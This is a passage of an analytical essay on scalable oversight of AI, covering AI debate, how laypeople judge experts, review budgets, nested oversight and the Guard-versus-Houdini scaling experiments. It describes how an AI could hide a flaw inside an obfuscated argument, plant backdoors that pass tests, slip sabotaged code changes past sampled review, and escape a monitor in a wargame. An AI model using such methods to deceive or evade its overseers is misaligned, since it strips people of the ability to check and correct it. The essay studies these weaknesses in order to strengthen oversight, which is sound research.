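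Neither side persuaded the other. bhauth concluded that such protocols were not useless, but were far from a solution to alignment. The DeepMind summary gives the sceptics some support. In the team's experiments, AI models served as both debaters and judges. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good, so the researchers suspected that the judges were the problem and planned to train better ones.

### Knowing how to choose a winner

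A judge who understands every claim in a debate may still not know how to decide who won. If she is told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing, she would naturally vote for the side she thinks is probably right. But this may not reward the debaters for the behaviour that makes debate work.

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of a long list. The first debater says 92. The second says the first half of the list comes to 50 and the second half to 41, for a total of 91. The judge can check that 50 and 41 make 91, but she can't check either subtotal. The first debater gives no details and tells her she should trust it because the debater who answers first can choose the true answer, leaving its opponent to defend a false one.

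If the judge believes this, the first debater wins by saying as little as possible. The second split its claim into parts, as the theory requires, but this only gave its opponent more to attack. If she trusts neither, she is no better off, because she has only unverified sums. Catching one debater in a lie doesn't settle the matter either, since the other may also be wrong.

Other simple rules also have faults. If the judge treats every unanswered claim as true, the debater who speaks last has an advantage. If she rules against the first debater to say something she can recognise as false, both debaters have a reason to avoid specific claims. The stricter rules of Barnes and colleagues prevent some of these problems by forcing the debaters to narrow their dispute.

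The judge could also reason from the number of rounds left. If nobody has challenged a statement, she assumes that its author could have defended it in the remaining rounds. When no rounds remain, she uses her best guess. The assumption is wrong early in training, before the systems have learned to challenge false statements, and this approach works better once they have. Even then, how much she can infer from a successful defence of a given length is an open research question.

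In the case of the box, the boss might have to rule against the inventor because the inventor lost a dispute about a voltmeter, even though the boss hasn't changed his mind about the box. To do this willingly, the boss has to trust the theory of the game. If he votes for what he believes, as a conscientious person might, he rewards the misleading demonstration. A rule is easier to learn than physics, and a developer could train judges to apply it. But good rules don't entirely remove the need for knowledge, because the judge still has to understand them, or at least follow them against her own opinion.

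### How a layperson chooses between experts

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, philosophers were asking when it is reasonable to rely on people who know more than oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gives what he calls a virtually endless list of things he believes without having evidence for them. He believes, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a particular kind of extra contraction.

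Hardwig argues that this dependence is rational. If he tried to work everything out for himself, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that laypeople depend on experts but denies that they lack evidence. If a layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, Almassi counts this as evidence for the belief.

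Both accounts allow a layperson to oversee something without understanding it, if the layperson has grounds for trusting the expert. The boss could reasonably rely on a physicist who plainly knows more than he does. In a debate, however, both sides know more than he does and they contradict each other, so if he followed the rule of deferring to whoever knows more, he would have to believe both.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman describes a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot assess their reasons directly. He considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, how qualified people rate them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

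A novice who can't follow the content of a dispute can still learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, the novice has some reason to prefer the first. But a quick and confident reply may show only skill in debate. Agreement among other experts is also limited evidence. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, however many of them there are.

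A novice can check an expert's past success without understanding the expert's methods. She can't follow an astronomer's calculations for an eclipse, but she can look up on the predicted day and see whether it happens. After enough correct predictions, she has a reason to trust the astronomer on matters she can't check.

Most of these signs are missing when the two experts are copies of one AI model. They have the same past record and the same qualifications, and both gain by winning. A hundred more copies may all share the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. The judge must rely mainly on how the two argue, and training has taught them to argue persuasively. Cross-examination makes up for a little of this loss. She can also check the model's record on questions whose answers are now known. From that record she can judge how far to trust the model in general, but not which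 copy to believe when the two disagree.

Courts face a practical version of this problem when the two parties' scientists disagree and a judge or jury without scientific training has to decide who is right. In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), the legal scholar Scott Brewer doubts that such a decision has a rational basis. Both scientists may have impressive credentials, and a witness's manner in court is a poor guide to whether the science is right. For Brewer, even a correct verdict is not good enough if the court reached it arbitrarily. He favours having someone who understands the science make the decision.

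Brewer therefore denies that Goldman's indirect signs are generally enough. The hospital could follow his advice by having a statistician judge the study instead of the manager. That works for readmissions, where statisticians understand the question, but it does not help with a question that no person understands.

### Buying what you cannot recognise

The same difficulty arises when someone pays an expert to do a job. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Wentworth takes Christiano to believe that checking whether someone has solved a problem is generally easy. If so, people could safely hand much of the work of aligning AI systems to other AI systems. Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the incompetence of the person handing over the work, who doesn't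 know what to pay attention to and may not even understand what she wants.

He sees this in the things around his house. If he picked a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator at random and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find faults that made his life worse and were worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. A desk may hold its owner's neck at a slightly awkward angle. The owner adjusts without thinking, her neck hurts hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the pain with the desk.

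Money does not make up for a judge's lack of understanding. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* argues that even if someone knew how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, Jeff Bezos could not pick that person out from the thousands who claim to know, some of them sincerely.

In 1774, as smallpox spread through Dorset, the English farmer Benjamin Jesty knew how to prevent it. He scratched pus from a cow with cowpox into the arms of his wife and two children, who suffered a mild illness and never caught smallpox. Louis XV of France died of the disease that May. He could have offered an enormous reward for a way to prevent it, but he could not have told Jesty from all the healers with worthless remedies.

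Supporters of scalable oversight often start from the opposite premise. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that evaluation is easier than generation. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, he says, but if a model points out a possible bug, he can tell whether it is real much more easily than he could have found it.

Confirming a bug is easier than finding it, but the reviewer also wants to know that there are no other bugs. A critic's failure to find more is evidence of this only if the critic is good at finding bugs, so the argument again depends on the opponent's ability. Confirming a bug also requires being able to read code, which Leike can do. If a critic told the hospital manager that the model's errors were not independent of one another, she could not confirm it.

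The belief that checking is easier than producing gets some of its appeal from the conjecture in computer science that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The conjecture does not cover problems whose solutions are hard to check, and for some of those, checking is harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

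The buyer in this example can protect herself by refusing any program that comes without a proof that it stops, and by rejecting any proof that is too hard to check. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but there is no known fast way to find them again from the product. If the seller hands over the primes along with the product, the buyer only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. Debate relies on this sort of help, because the debaters give the judge more than a bare answer. These examples don't show whether a formal proof is enough for real questions.

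An example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay shows a limit of such help. An AI gives a shopper a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best for her, given her long-term values. She could have a computer check every step, but the proof has to begin with assumptions about her values, and she doesn't understand her values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct.

Several readers thought Wentworth had changed the question. Christiano's claim was that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. It is easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one, and people live better by buying things than by making everything themselves. Wentworth replied that buyers easily get the properties they can check, but these usually don't include everything that matters to them. He thinks one hard-to-verify property is enough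 for an AI system to cause a disaster, if human survival depends on that property.

This reply is strong where a single hidden fault would be catastrophic. It is weaker as an argument against using AI systems for ordinary work, where a product with some unnoticed faults can still be worth having. His household examples also lack an opponent. Debate would give the desk's seller a rival who gains by warning the buyer about her neck, and she could probably understand the warning. A rival would have helped less in the smallpox case, because Louis XV's doctors could have attacked Jesty's method in terms that the king found convincing.

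### How science finds out what nobody knew

If a judge could never assess a claim beyond her existing knowledge, it would be hard to explain how science makes progress. Scientists regularly establish truths that nobody knew beforehand, with no answer key to check them against. One way they do this is by testing ideas against outcomes, such as whether a theory predicts the result of an experiment or whether a bridge design can support traffic.

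On this reply, the third premise is false because the judge can observe what happens even if she does not understand why. Louis XV's court could have tested Jesty's method against the other remedies by treating groups of people and counting who later caught smallpox. This would not have required knowing how immunity works, but it would have required knowing how to run a fair comparison, and that knowledge was also rare in 1774.

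The boss can also judge by the outcome. If the box hides a ten-kilogram lithium battery, a one-kilowatt heater will drain it in two or three hours, and he can notice the heater going cold without any concept of energy. If the heater is still warm after a week, he has learned less, because the box may contain a better fuel. Without some physics, he doesn't know how long the heater must run to rule that out.

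Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. Manufacturers sold hydrogenated vegetable oil for decades before its harm to health became clear. Some fields, such as philosophy, make progress with few or no experiments.

When scientists cannot judge work by its outcomes, they often rely on peer review, which is closer to debate because it rewards people for convincing a judge. Peer review works fairly well in mathematics, where other mathematicians can check a proof. But in several other fields, researchers learned to try different analyses until one gave a publishable result, and many of their findings later failed to replicate. Much good research comes instead from people who care about a problem and honestly share what they find. A developer cannot assume this motive in an AI system whose honesty is in question.

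The hospital manager could test home visits herself by offering them to half of next year's eligible patients, chosen by lottery, and counting readmissions in both halves. She wouldn't have to understand the regression in the twelve-page report. But some patients would again quit early, and she would have to know to count them in the group that was offered visits. If she left them out, she would repeat the mistake that made the first study wrong.

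## The case that the size of the gap decides

The manager's own trial would take a year and settle one report. If the system writes two hundred reports in that year, she can't test them all, even though she could test any one of them. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris treats this problem as more central to oversight than actions whose subtle properties people can't understand at all. On this view, debate and similar techniques reduce the work needed to reach a good verdict. A wider gap between judge and system increases that work, so oversight gets worse gradually.

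### Thirty-six seconds per action

Suppose an AI coding agent makes 100,000 changes to a company's software in a year, and the company pays for 1,000 hours of human review. Spread evenly, that is 36 seconds per change, enough to read a few lines but not to find out what the surrounding code does. The company could instead pick 1% of the changes at random and spend an hour on each.

The better plan depends on the purpose of the reviews. If they are meant to train the agent, a thousand careful verdicts may well be more useful than a hundred thousand hasty ones, because hasty verdicts reward changes that merely look right. If they are meant to stop sabotage, the sample is a weak defence, because it has only a 1% chance of including any one sabotaged change. If the agent sabotages 100 changes, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and with 300 the chance is 95%.

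Some flaws also take more than an hour to find. If each review takes four hours, roughly the afternoon the statistician needed for the readmissions study, the budget covers 250 of the 100,000 changes. AI assistance could let reviewers check more in the same time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge those lines. If such help cut an hour's review to five minutes with no loss of accuracy, the company could check 12,000 changes instead of 1,000.

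More reviewing does not always mean more safety, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an automatic guard that decides which of an AI agent's actions to pass to a person. Passing on too few lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, but passing on too many overloads the reviewer, who starts approving without really looking. In the model, sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending a well-chosen share. This follows from the assumption that her judgement declines steadily as the load grows. The paper has no data on real reviewers, so the company can't use it to work out its own limit.

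The company also chooses how much to spend on oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company may have the expertise, staff and tools to close this gap and still skip reviews because of their cost or out of negligence.

For training, Shlegeris thinks people overlook buying far fewer, much more expensive verdicts. This could be the best strategy if larger models learn more from each verdict, and he would like to see research on the trade-off. A commenter under his post cited a study that found this to be true of larger reinforcement-learning models, though in a multi-agent setting.

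He also distinguishes throughput, the number of verdicts a budget buys, from latency, the time until a verdict arrives. Ten reviewers finish a backlog sooner than one, but a change that takes one person a week to understand may still take most of that week. Meanwhile, an agent that needs approval has to wait, and a model in training may no longer show the behaviour under review.

### When "too costly" becomes "impossible"

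Shlegeris acknowledges that the distinction between an unaffordable check and an impossible one disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. Some would cost more to check than the AI project's whole budget, and it makes no difference to the developer whether an infinite budget would have been enough. In the coding example, the distinction matters for any change that takes between 36 seconds and 1,000 hours to check, a 100,000-fold range. Shlegeris thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a review using the project's whole budget would miss a dangerous action by such a system, but very plausible that the actual review would miss it.

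The argument therefore depends on the first dangerous systems being only modestly superhuman. It also assumes that enough hours produce understanding, which is a practical version of Shah's universality assumption. A thousand hours of the manager's time might be worth less than one afternoon of the statistician's, so the budget has to pay for the right people as well as more time. If nobody has the expertise, part of the budget has to pay for developing it, and a single verdict then costs as much as a research programme.

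One reader of the post asked what it would mean to understand a single action. If an AI system in a maze turns left, there seems to be nothing to understand about the turn apart from the plan for the whole maze. The reply described a system that fixes a bug, tests its code and submits the result for review. To rate the fix and check that it doesn't add a security hole, the reviewer needs to know some of the surrounding code, the tests and the purpose of the fix, but not the best possible fix. In the maze, she could judge only where the system ends up and how long it takes, since the individual turns are unlikely to have harmful side effects.

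The reader then suggested that people would really be judging solutions to subproblems, perhaps assuming that the system had solved still smaller subproblems well. Another participant thought that understanding an action requires breaking it into steps with specific aims, including steps that an AI system proposes. If so, the effort needed to check an action depends on how well someone can break it down, and two changes of the same length could take vastly different amounts of effort to check.

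Another commenter agreed with the quantitative picture and called doubly-efficient debate its purest case, because the protocol is all about how much computation each party needs. The commenter added that other difficulties return as the setting gets more realistic, and gave obfuscated arguments as an example. Giving the judge more time doesn't help much with obfuscated arguments, since the debaters can't find the flaw either.

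### Crossing a wide gap in stages

Developers might avoid a wide gap by bootstrapping. People oversee a system slightly more capable than they are, that system helps them oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version, in which a person answers questions with a model's help. The model learns to imitate their joint answers, so the person has a better assistant in the next round. Whenever the model changes, the person inspects it with the current model's help.

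*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* argues that scalable oversight seems to raise a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because using AI overseers to make AI systems trustworthy requires overseers that are already trustworthy. Developers can't avoid this problem by using only people, because, according to the same post, all available human labour would probably be too little for robust alignment.

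The chain could begin with work that people can check by other means. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. AI systems could then do a huge amount of this research, and that would help people automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. The first overseers would then have a track record that people could check without relying on another AI system, though only on work that is easier to evaluate.

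Each stage also has to be small. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities don't jump sharply when computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. They can accept surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. In support, they cite a historical search that found several sudden advances equal to more than a century of earlier progress, though its author still thought such a jump in AI relatively unlikely. Average scores across many tests have also risen fairly predictably with computing power. On individual tasks, models have rarely gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and in the few cases where they did, the step involved increasing computing power about tenfold or more.

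A jump in one narrow ability could still break the chain if that ability is deceiving the overseer. Continuous progress can also be fast. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, so several small steps might come in quick succession, and humans would then judge many of them too late. Under their plan, AI systems would therefore do the vast majority of the thinking that safety work requires, which makes the reliability of the early overseers even more important.

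Errors may pass along the chain too. If each of ten stages has an independent 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. At 99% per stage, the figure is about 90%. Real stages are not independent. An overseer that has learned to overlook studies with missing patients may approve a successor that also overlooks them, and nothing at the next stage will reveal the fault. The dependence could also reduce errors, since a more capable overseer may be better at finding situations in which its successor would misbehave.

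### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game to measure how it changes with ability. The Guard, typically the less capable player, tries to oversee the Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. Only the difference between two scores matters. A Guard with score *E*_G beats a Houdini with score *E*_H with probability

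*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Players with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A Guard 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%. Shah and colleagues give a comparison from chess, where the best program was rated 3643 in 2024 and the highest human rating ever was 2882. That 761-point difference gives the program an expected score of 98.8%.

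Engels and colleagues gave each model one score as Guard and another as Houdini in every game. For general ability they used a separate Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They then asked how skill in a game, *E*_d, depends on general ability, *g*. Their answer is a line with two flat ends:

- Below some level *g*₁, a player is too weak for the game, and a little more ability makes no difference. A toddler loses every game of chess.
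- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line, *E*_d = *E*_d₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁), where *E*_d₁ is the height of the lower plateau and α is the number of game points gained per point of general ability.
- Above *g*₂, a player can't play any better. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

The researchers tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their results showed both plateaus and the slope between them. The upper plateau began once models found the best strategy.

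The upper plateau matters for oversight because if a task limits how well anyone can deceive, a Guard near that limit can keep up with a Houdini of any ability. But if the Guard reaches its own limit first, making it smarter doesn't help.

### Four games

In Mafia, the Guards are five villagers who try to identify the one hidden enemy among them by talking and voting, while the enemy eliminates them one at a time. In Debate, the Guard judges a three-round debate between Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result for one secret input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the events and decides after five turns whether the system escaped.

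| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a gap of 400 general Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | stays level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slightly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | stays mostly level | 9.4% |

The success rates assume the best number of intermediate overseers. Debate's estimated rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two answers. A random player in the other games almost never wins, so debate's much higher rate does not necessarily mean it works better.

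The slopes also need careful interpretation. Debaters' skill stays level partly because one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, so extra ability helps both sides and largely cancels out. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from strong models were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weak models, so the steep slope measures programming skill more than skill at deception.

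Engels and colleagues conclude that in a good oversight game, the Guard starts with an advantage and benefits more from extra ability than the Houdini does. Both properties depend on the game's rules, so even in this framework the size of the gap alone does not decide the outcome.

General ability may also be a poor guide to oversight skill. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors that had to detect leaked information. In the easiest condition, the leaked value was the wrong type for the requested field, such as a telephone number in place of a date. A 20-line program detected this perfectly, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. When told what to compare, they reached at least 99.7%. The test found no link between a monitor's general capability and how far it fell short, though with nine models it could have detected only a large effect. The monitors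 were able to make the comparison but did not know which one to make, and a small gap in general ability would not have fixed that.

### When intermediate overseers help

Engels and colleagues then modelled bootstrapping, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted Guard oversees a Houdini somewhat stronger than itself. If the Guard succeeds, the Houdini becomes the trusted Guard in the next stage. With *n* stages, each covers 1/*n* of the total gap in general ability, and the whole chain succeeds only if every stage does. Adding stages makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail.

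Suppose that one point of general ability is worth one point of game skill for both players. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability, and let *A* be the Guard's advantage in game skill over a Houdini of equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

*p*(*n*) = (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*).

For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results:

| Guard's win rate against a Houdini of equal ability | One stage | Two stages | Five stages |
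|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (*A* = 0) | 9.1% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 91% (*A* = 400) | 50.0% | 57.7% | 47.9% |
| 99% (*A* = 800) | 90.9% | 94.0% | 92.4% |

In the top row, splitting the gap into stages makes oversight less likely to succeed. Each stage is easier than the full gap, but the Guard still loses more than half the time at every stage, and the losses compound. Two stages help in the lower rows, where the game favours the Guard. Bootstrapping therefore needs both small steps and an overseer with a clear advantage over a system of its own ability. Debate's supporters hope good rules will provide that advantage.

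If the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of stages grows with the gap, reaching about one stage for every 174 points in the extreme case. In three of the four measured games, Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard's skill rises faster than the Houdini's, and the best number of stages increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two stages are best over a middle range of gaps, but a single stage is best beyond that range because the Houdini's skill has overtaken the Guard's. Success generally falls as the gap widens, even with the best number of stages.

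### From win rates to real supervision

The estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the data. The 14 models in the study had Arena scores between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither player reaches a plateau, although plateaus are central to their theory. They also tested only single stages and multiplied the results, which gives the wrong answer if a blind spot passes from one overseer to the next.

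The scores are imperfect. Arena ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as how capable the model is. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and a system that learned deception in training might be better or worse at it. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. A model that writes a good escape story for a narrator might fail to carry out the plan on a real computer network.

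The framework may be more useful than its current numbers. Engels and colleagues point out that regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. They hope that realistic games will one day allow similar estimates of the risk of losing control of AI systems. Even a low failure rate would add up over repeated runs. If a developer ran a complete chain at regular intervals, with a 10% chance of permanent failure each time, the chance of still being in control would drop below half after seven runs.

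A supervisor also has to avoid blocking honest work. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini wins if its altered program passes the tests, fails on the secret input and escapes the Guard's suspicion. These conditions don't account for false alarms. Most of the coding agent's 100,000 changes would presumably be harmless. If a Guard wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewing each for an hour would use up the company's review budget.

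## Whether hard claims break down into steps a weak judge can check

The reviewers with 36 seconds per change would get far more done if someone could tell them where to look. Debate is supposed to do this through decomposition, which means splitting a claim into sub-claims that together settle whether it is true. The splitting continues until it reaches a leaf claim, one small enough for the judge to check directly.

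Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can answer a hard question by way of easier ones. Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of it in the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. In the strong version, a person can split any question herself and combine the answers. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of sub-claims, and a person can check each claim at the bottom and check that every other claim follows from the ones below it. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters do the splitting, but they have to be capable enough to find the tree.

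When the answer is false, the opponent also has to find the false branch. This is where debates between people broke down.

### A thousand assertions, one of them false

Let *N* be a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has written down. Nobody knows a fast way to find the primes, but a quick test shows that *N* isn't prime. One such test uses the fact that if *N* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*N*−1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

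Alice claims that *N* is prime, but it is the product of two primes. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range from 2 to √*N* into 1,000 intervals and asserts that each one contains no factor of *N*. If all 1,000 assertions were true, *N* would be prime. Exactly one is false, because the smaller of the two primes lies in exactly one interval. Bob has run a quick primality test and knows that at least one assertion is false, but he would have to find the factor to say which, and he can't. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, and she could write the list without knowing.

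Under the usual rules, Bob picks one assertion to dispute. He can only guess, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the debate continues about a true assertion, and Alice wins. Each interval contains about 10³⁰⁵ numbers, far too many for the judge to check, so Alice has to split the one Bob picked. If she splits it into another 1,000 intervals, Bob's chance of picking the false assertion both times is one in a million.

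This is an obfuscated argument, because neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano use a version of this example in *Debate update* (2020) and point out that Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's argument. When Bob argues that *N* has factors because the test is reliable, he has to prove that the test works, and that proof has steps too. Alice replies that she can't say which step is wrong, but one must be, since her own argument is good. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a mistake somewhere.

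Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob's proof is much easier than finding the factors of *N*, and he might convince the judge of that. She could then treat the failure to find a mistake in his proof as evidence that there is none, without drawing the same conclusion about Alice's argument. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments where the difference in difficulty is harder to explain.

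### What the physics debates showed

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics puzzles, judged by paid workers who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Stricter rules stopped dishonest debaters from dodging questions or changing what they meant. But these debaters could still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

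The method doesn't require knowing where the error is. The debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then asserts the sub-claim and asserts that it implies her answer. Barnes and Christiano work this out in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, choose some statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

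- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If *A* is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. The debater can defend each assertion with another pair built the same way, which gives four assertions, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and one picked at random is almost certainly true.

An honest argument can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of the honest arguments for their puzzles, and each had about 30 sub-claims before they had expanded half of it. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a probability was about 100% or 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something before she could side with the honest debater. An error in any one of many places would have defeated the honest argument, so she couldn't reject arguments merely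 for being long and fragile.

One reader suggested a further debate about whether an argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's reasons may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove it. This is bhauth's point that a person can be right without being able to say why. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can support that confidence with a written argument a layperson could check step by step.

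The evidence comes from a small team's own attempts. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Trained AI debaters might be better than people at finding such flaws, or better at hiding them. But the method is simple enough that a system rewarded for winning could plausibly discover it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would reveal any flaw in it. This is the case if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it can fail only by containing many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Later researchers have tried to build protocols for both kinds.

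### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the first route in their work on doubly-efficient debate, which forbids Alice from leaving anything implicit.

1. The parties start from a set of instructions for solving the problem. If there are none, Alice proposes a solution along with an argument for it, and the instructions say how to check that argument.
2. Alice writes out everything she does to carry out the instructions, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
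3. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Alice's trick with the intervals fails under these rules because a person can't judge the step "There is no factor here". She would have to write out the divisions behind it, about 10³⁰⁸ across all the intervals, whereas Bob can write out the quick test in full.

If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows.

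People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgements as probabilistic. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might say that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

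For this to work, the final answer must not depend on tiny errors in these probabilities. Let *K* be a number such that errors of at most δ in the individual judgements change the probability of the final answer by no more than *K*δ. *K* is small if the final answer is an average over many people's answers, and large if it is whether an odd number of them said yes, because changing one answer reverses that result. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², and even a constant number can be large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires millions of samples to settle one disputed step, although that number was chosen to make a proof work and may be far larger than necessary.

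The main limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. For software, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, and an argument for that answer that a person could follow may be too long to write. The protocol therefore covers a narrower class of problems than the PSPACE result for all-powerful debaters.

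*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the same researchers, describes how they tried to get around this. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one takes 1,000 steps that a person can judge, so the full explanation has a million steps. If Alice instead writes down her own 1,000 steps and explains only the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But Bob now has to know which step to dispute. The obfuscated argument works again, because Alice can write down 1,000 steps that include one error, and neither of them knows which step is wrong.

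The post suggests letting Bob expose this kind of bluff. In the prime example, he secretly picks two primes of his own and multiplies them, so he knows which interval contains a factor. He then shows the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know that the interval contains no factor, he can prove it wrong.

For this to work, Bob must be able to make problems that he can solve and that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. He can do this with products of primes, but not in general. For example, some cryptographic puzzles ask for an input that a scrambling function turns into a fixed output, and making a solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. A reader asked what would happen if the copy answered "I don't know". That should count against Alice only if Bob's problem is about as hard as hers. The researchers acknowledged in their reply that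 they didn't know how to state this condition in a useful way.

### Making the liar locate the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to choose where to look, which he couldn't do. Alice, the prover, makes that choice, and Bob only has to say how likely each of her sub-claims is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
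2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that sub-claim until the judge can answer it directly.

Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error when she is right about its direction, and loses points when she is wrong. Bob's score is the opposite of hers. In the last round, his error is the difference between his estimate and the judge's answer. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his estimate and what his next set of estimates implies, so that he can't change his mind without being noticed.

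Suppose Alice says that *N* is prime and splits the range up to √*N* into ten parts. Bob has run the quick test, so he says that *N* is almost certainly not prime and that exactly one part contains a factor. He doesn't know which one, so he gives each part a 90% chance of containing none. Alice has to pick a part and say whether 90% is too low or too high. To keep the calculation short, assume the judge can immediately check whether that part contains a factor. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice can't gain points on average because she doesn't know where the factor is, although not knowing helped her before.

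Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can choose estimates that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, using a moderate multiple of her computing effort. Their bound on his effort grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. The factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and exceeds 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice has to split claims into a few parts at a time.

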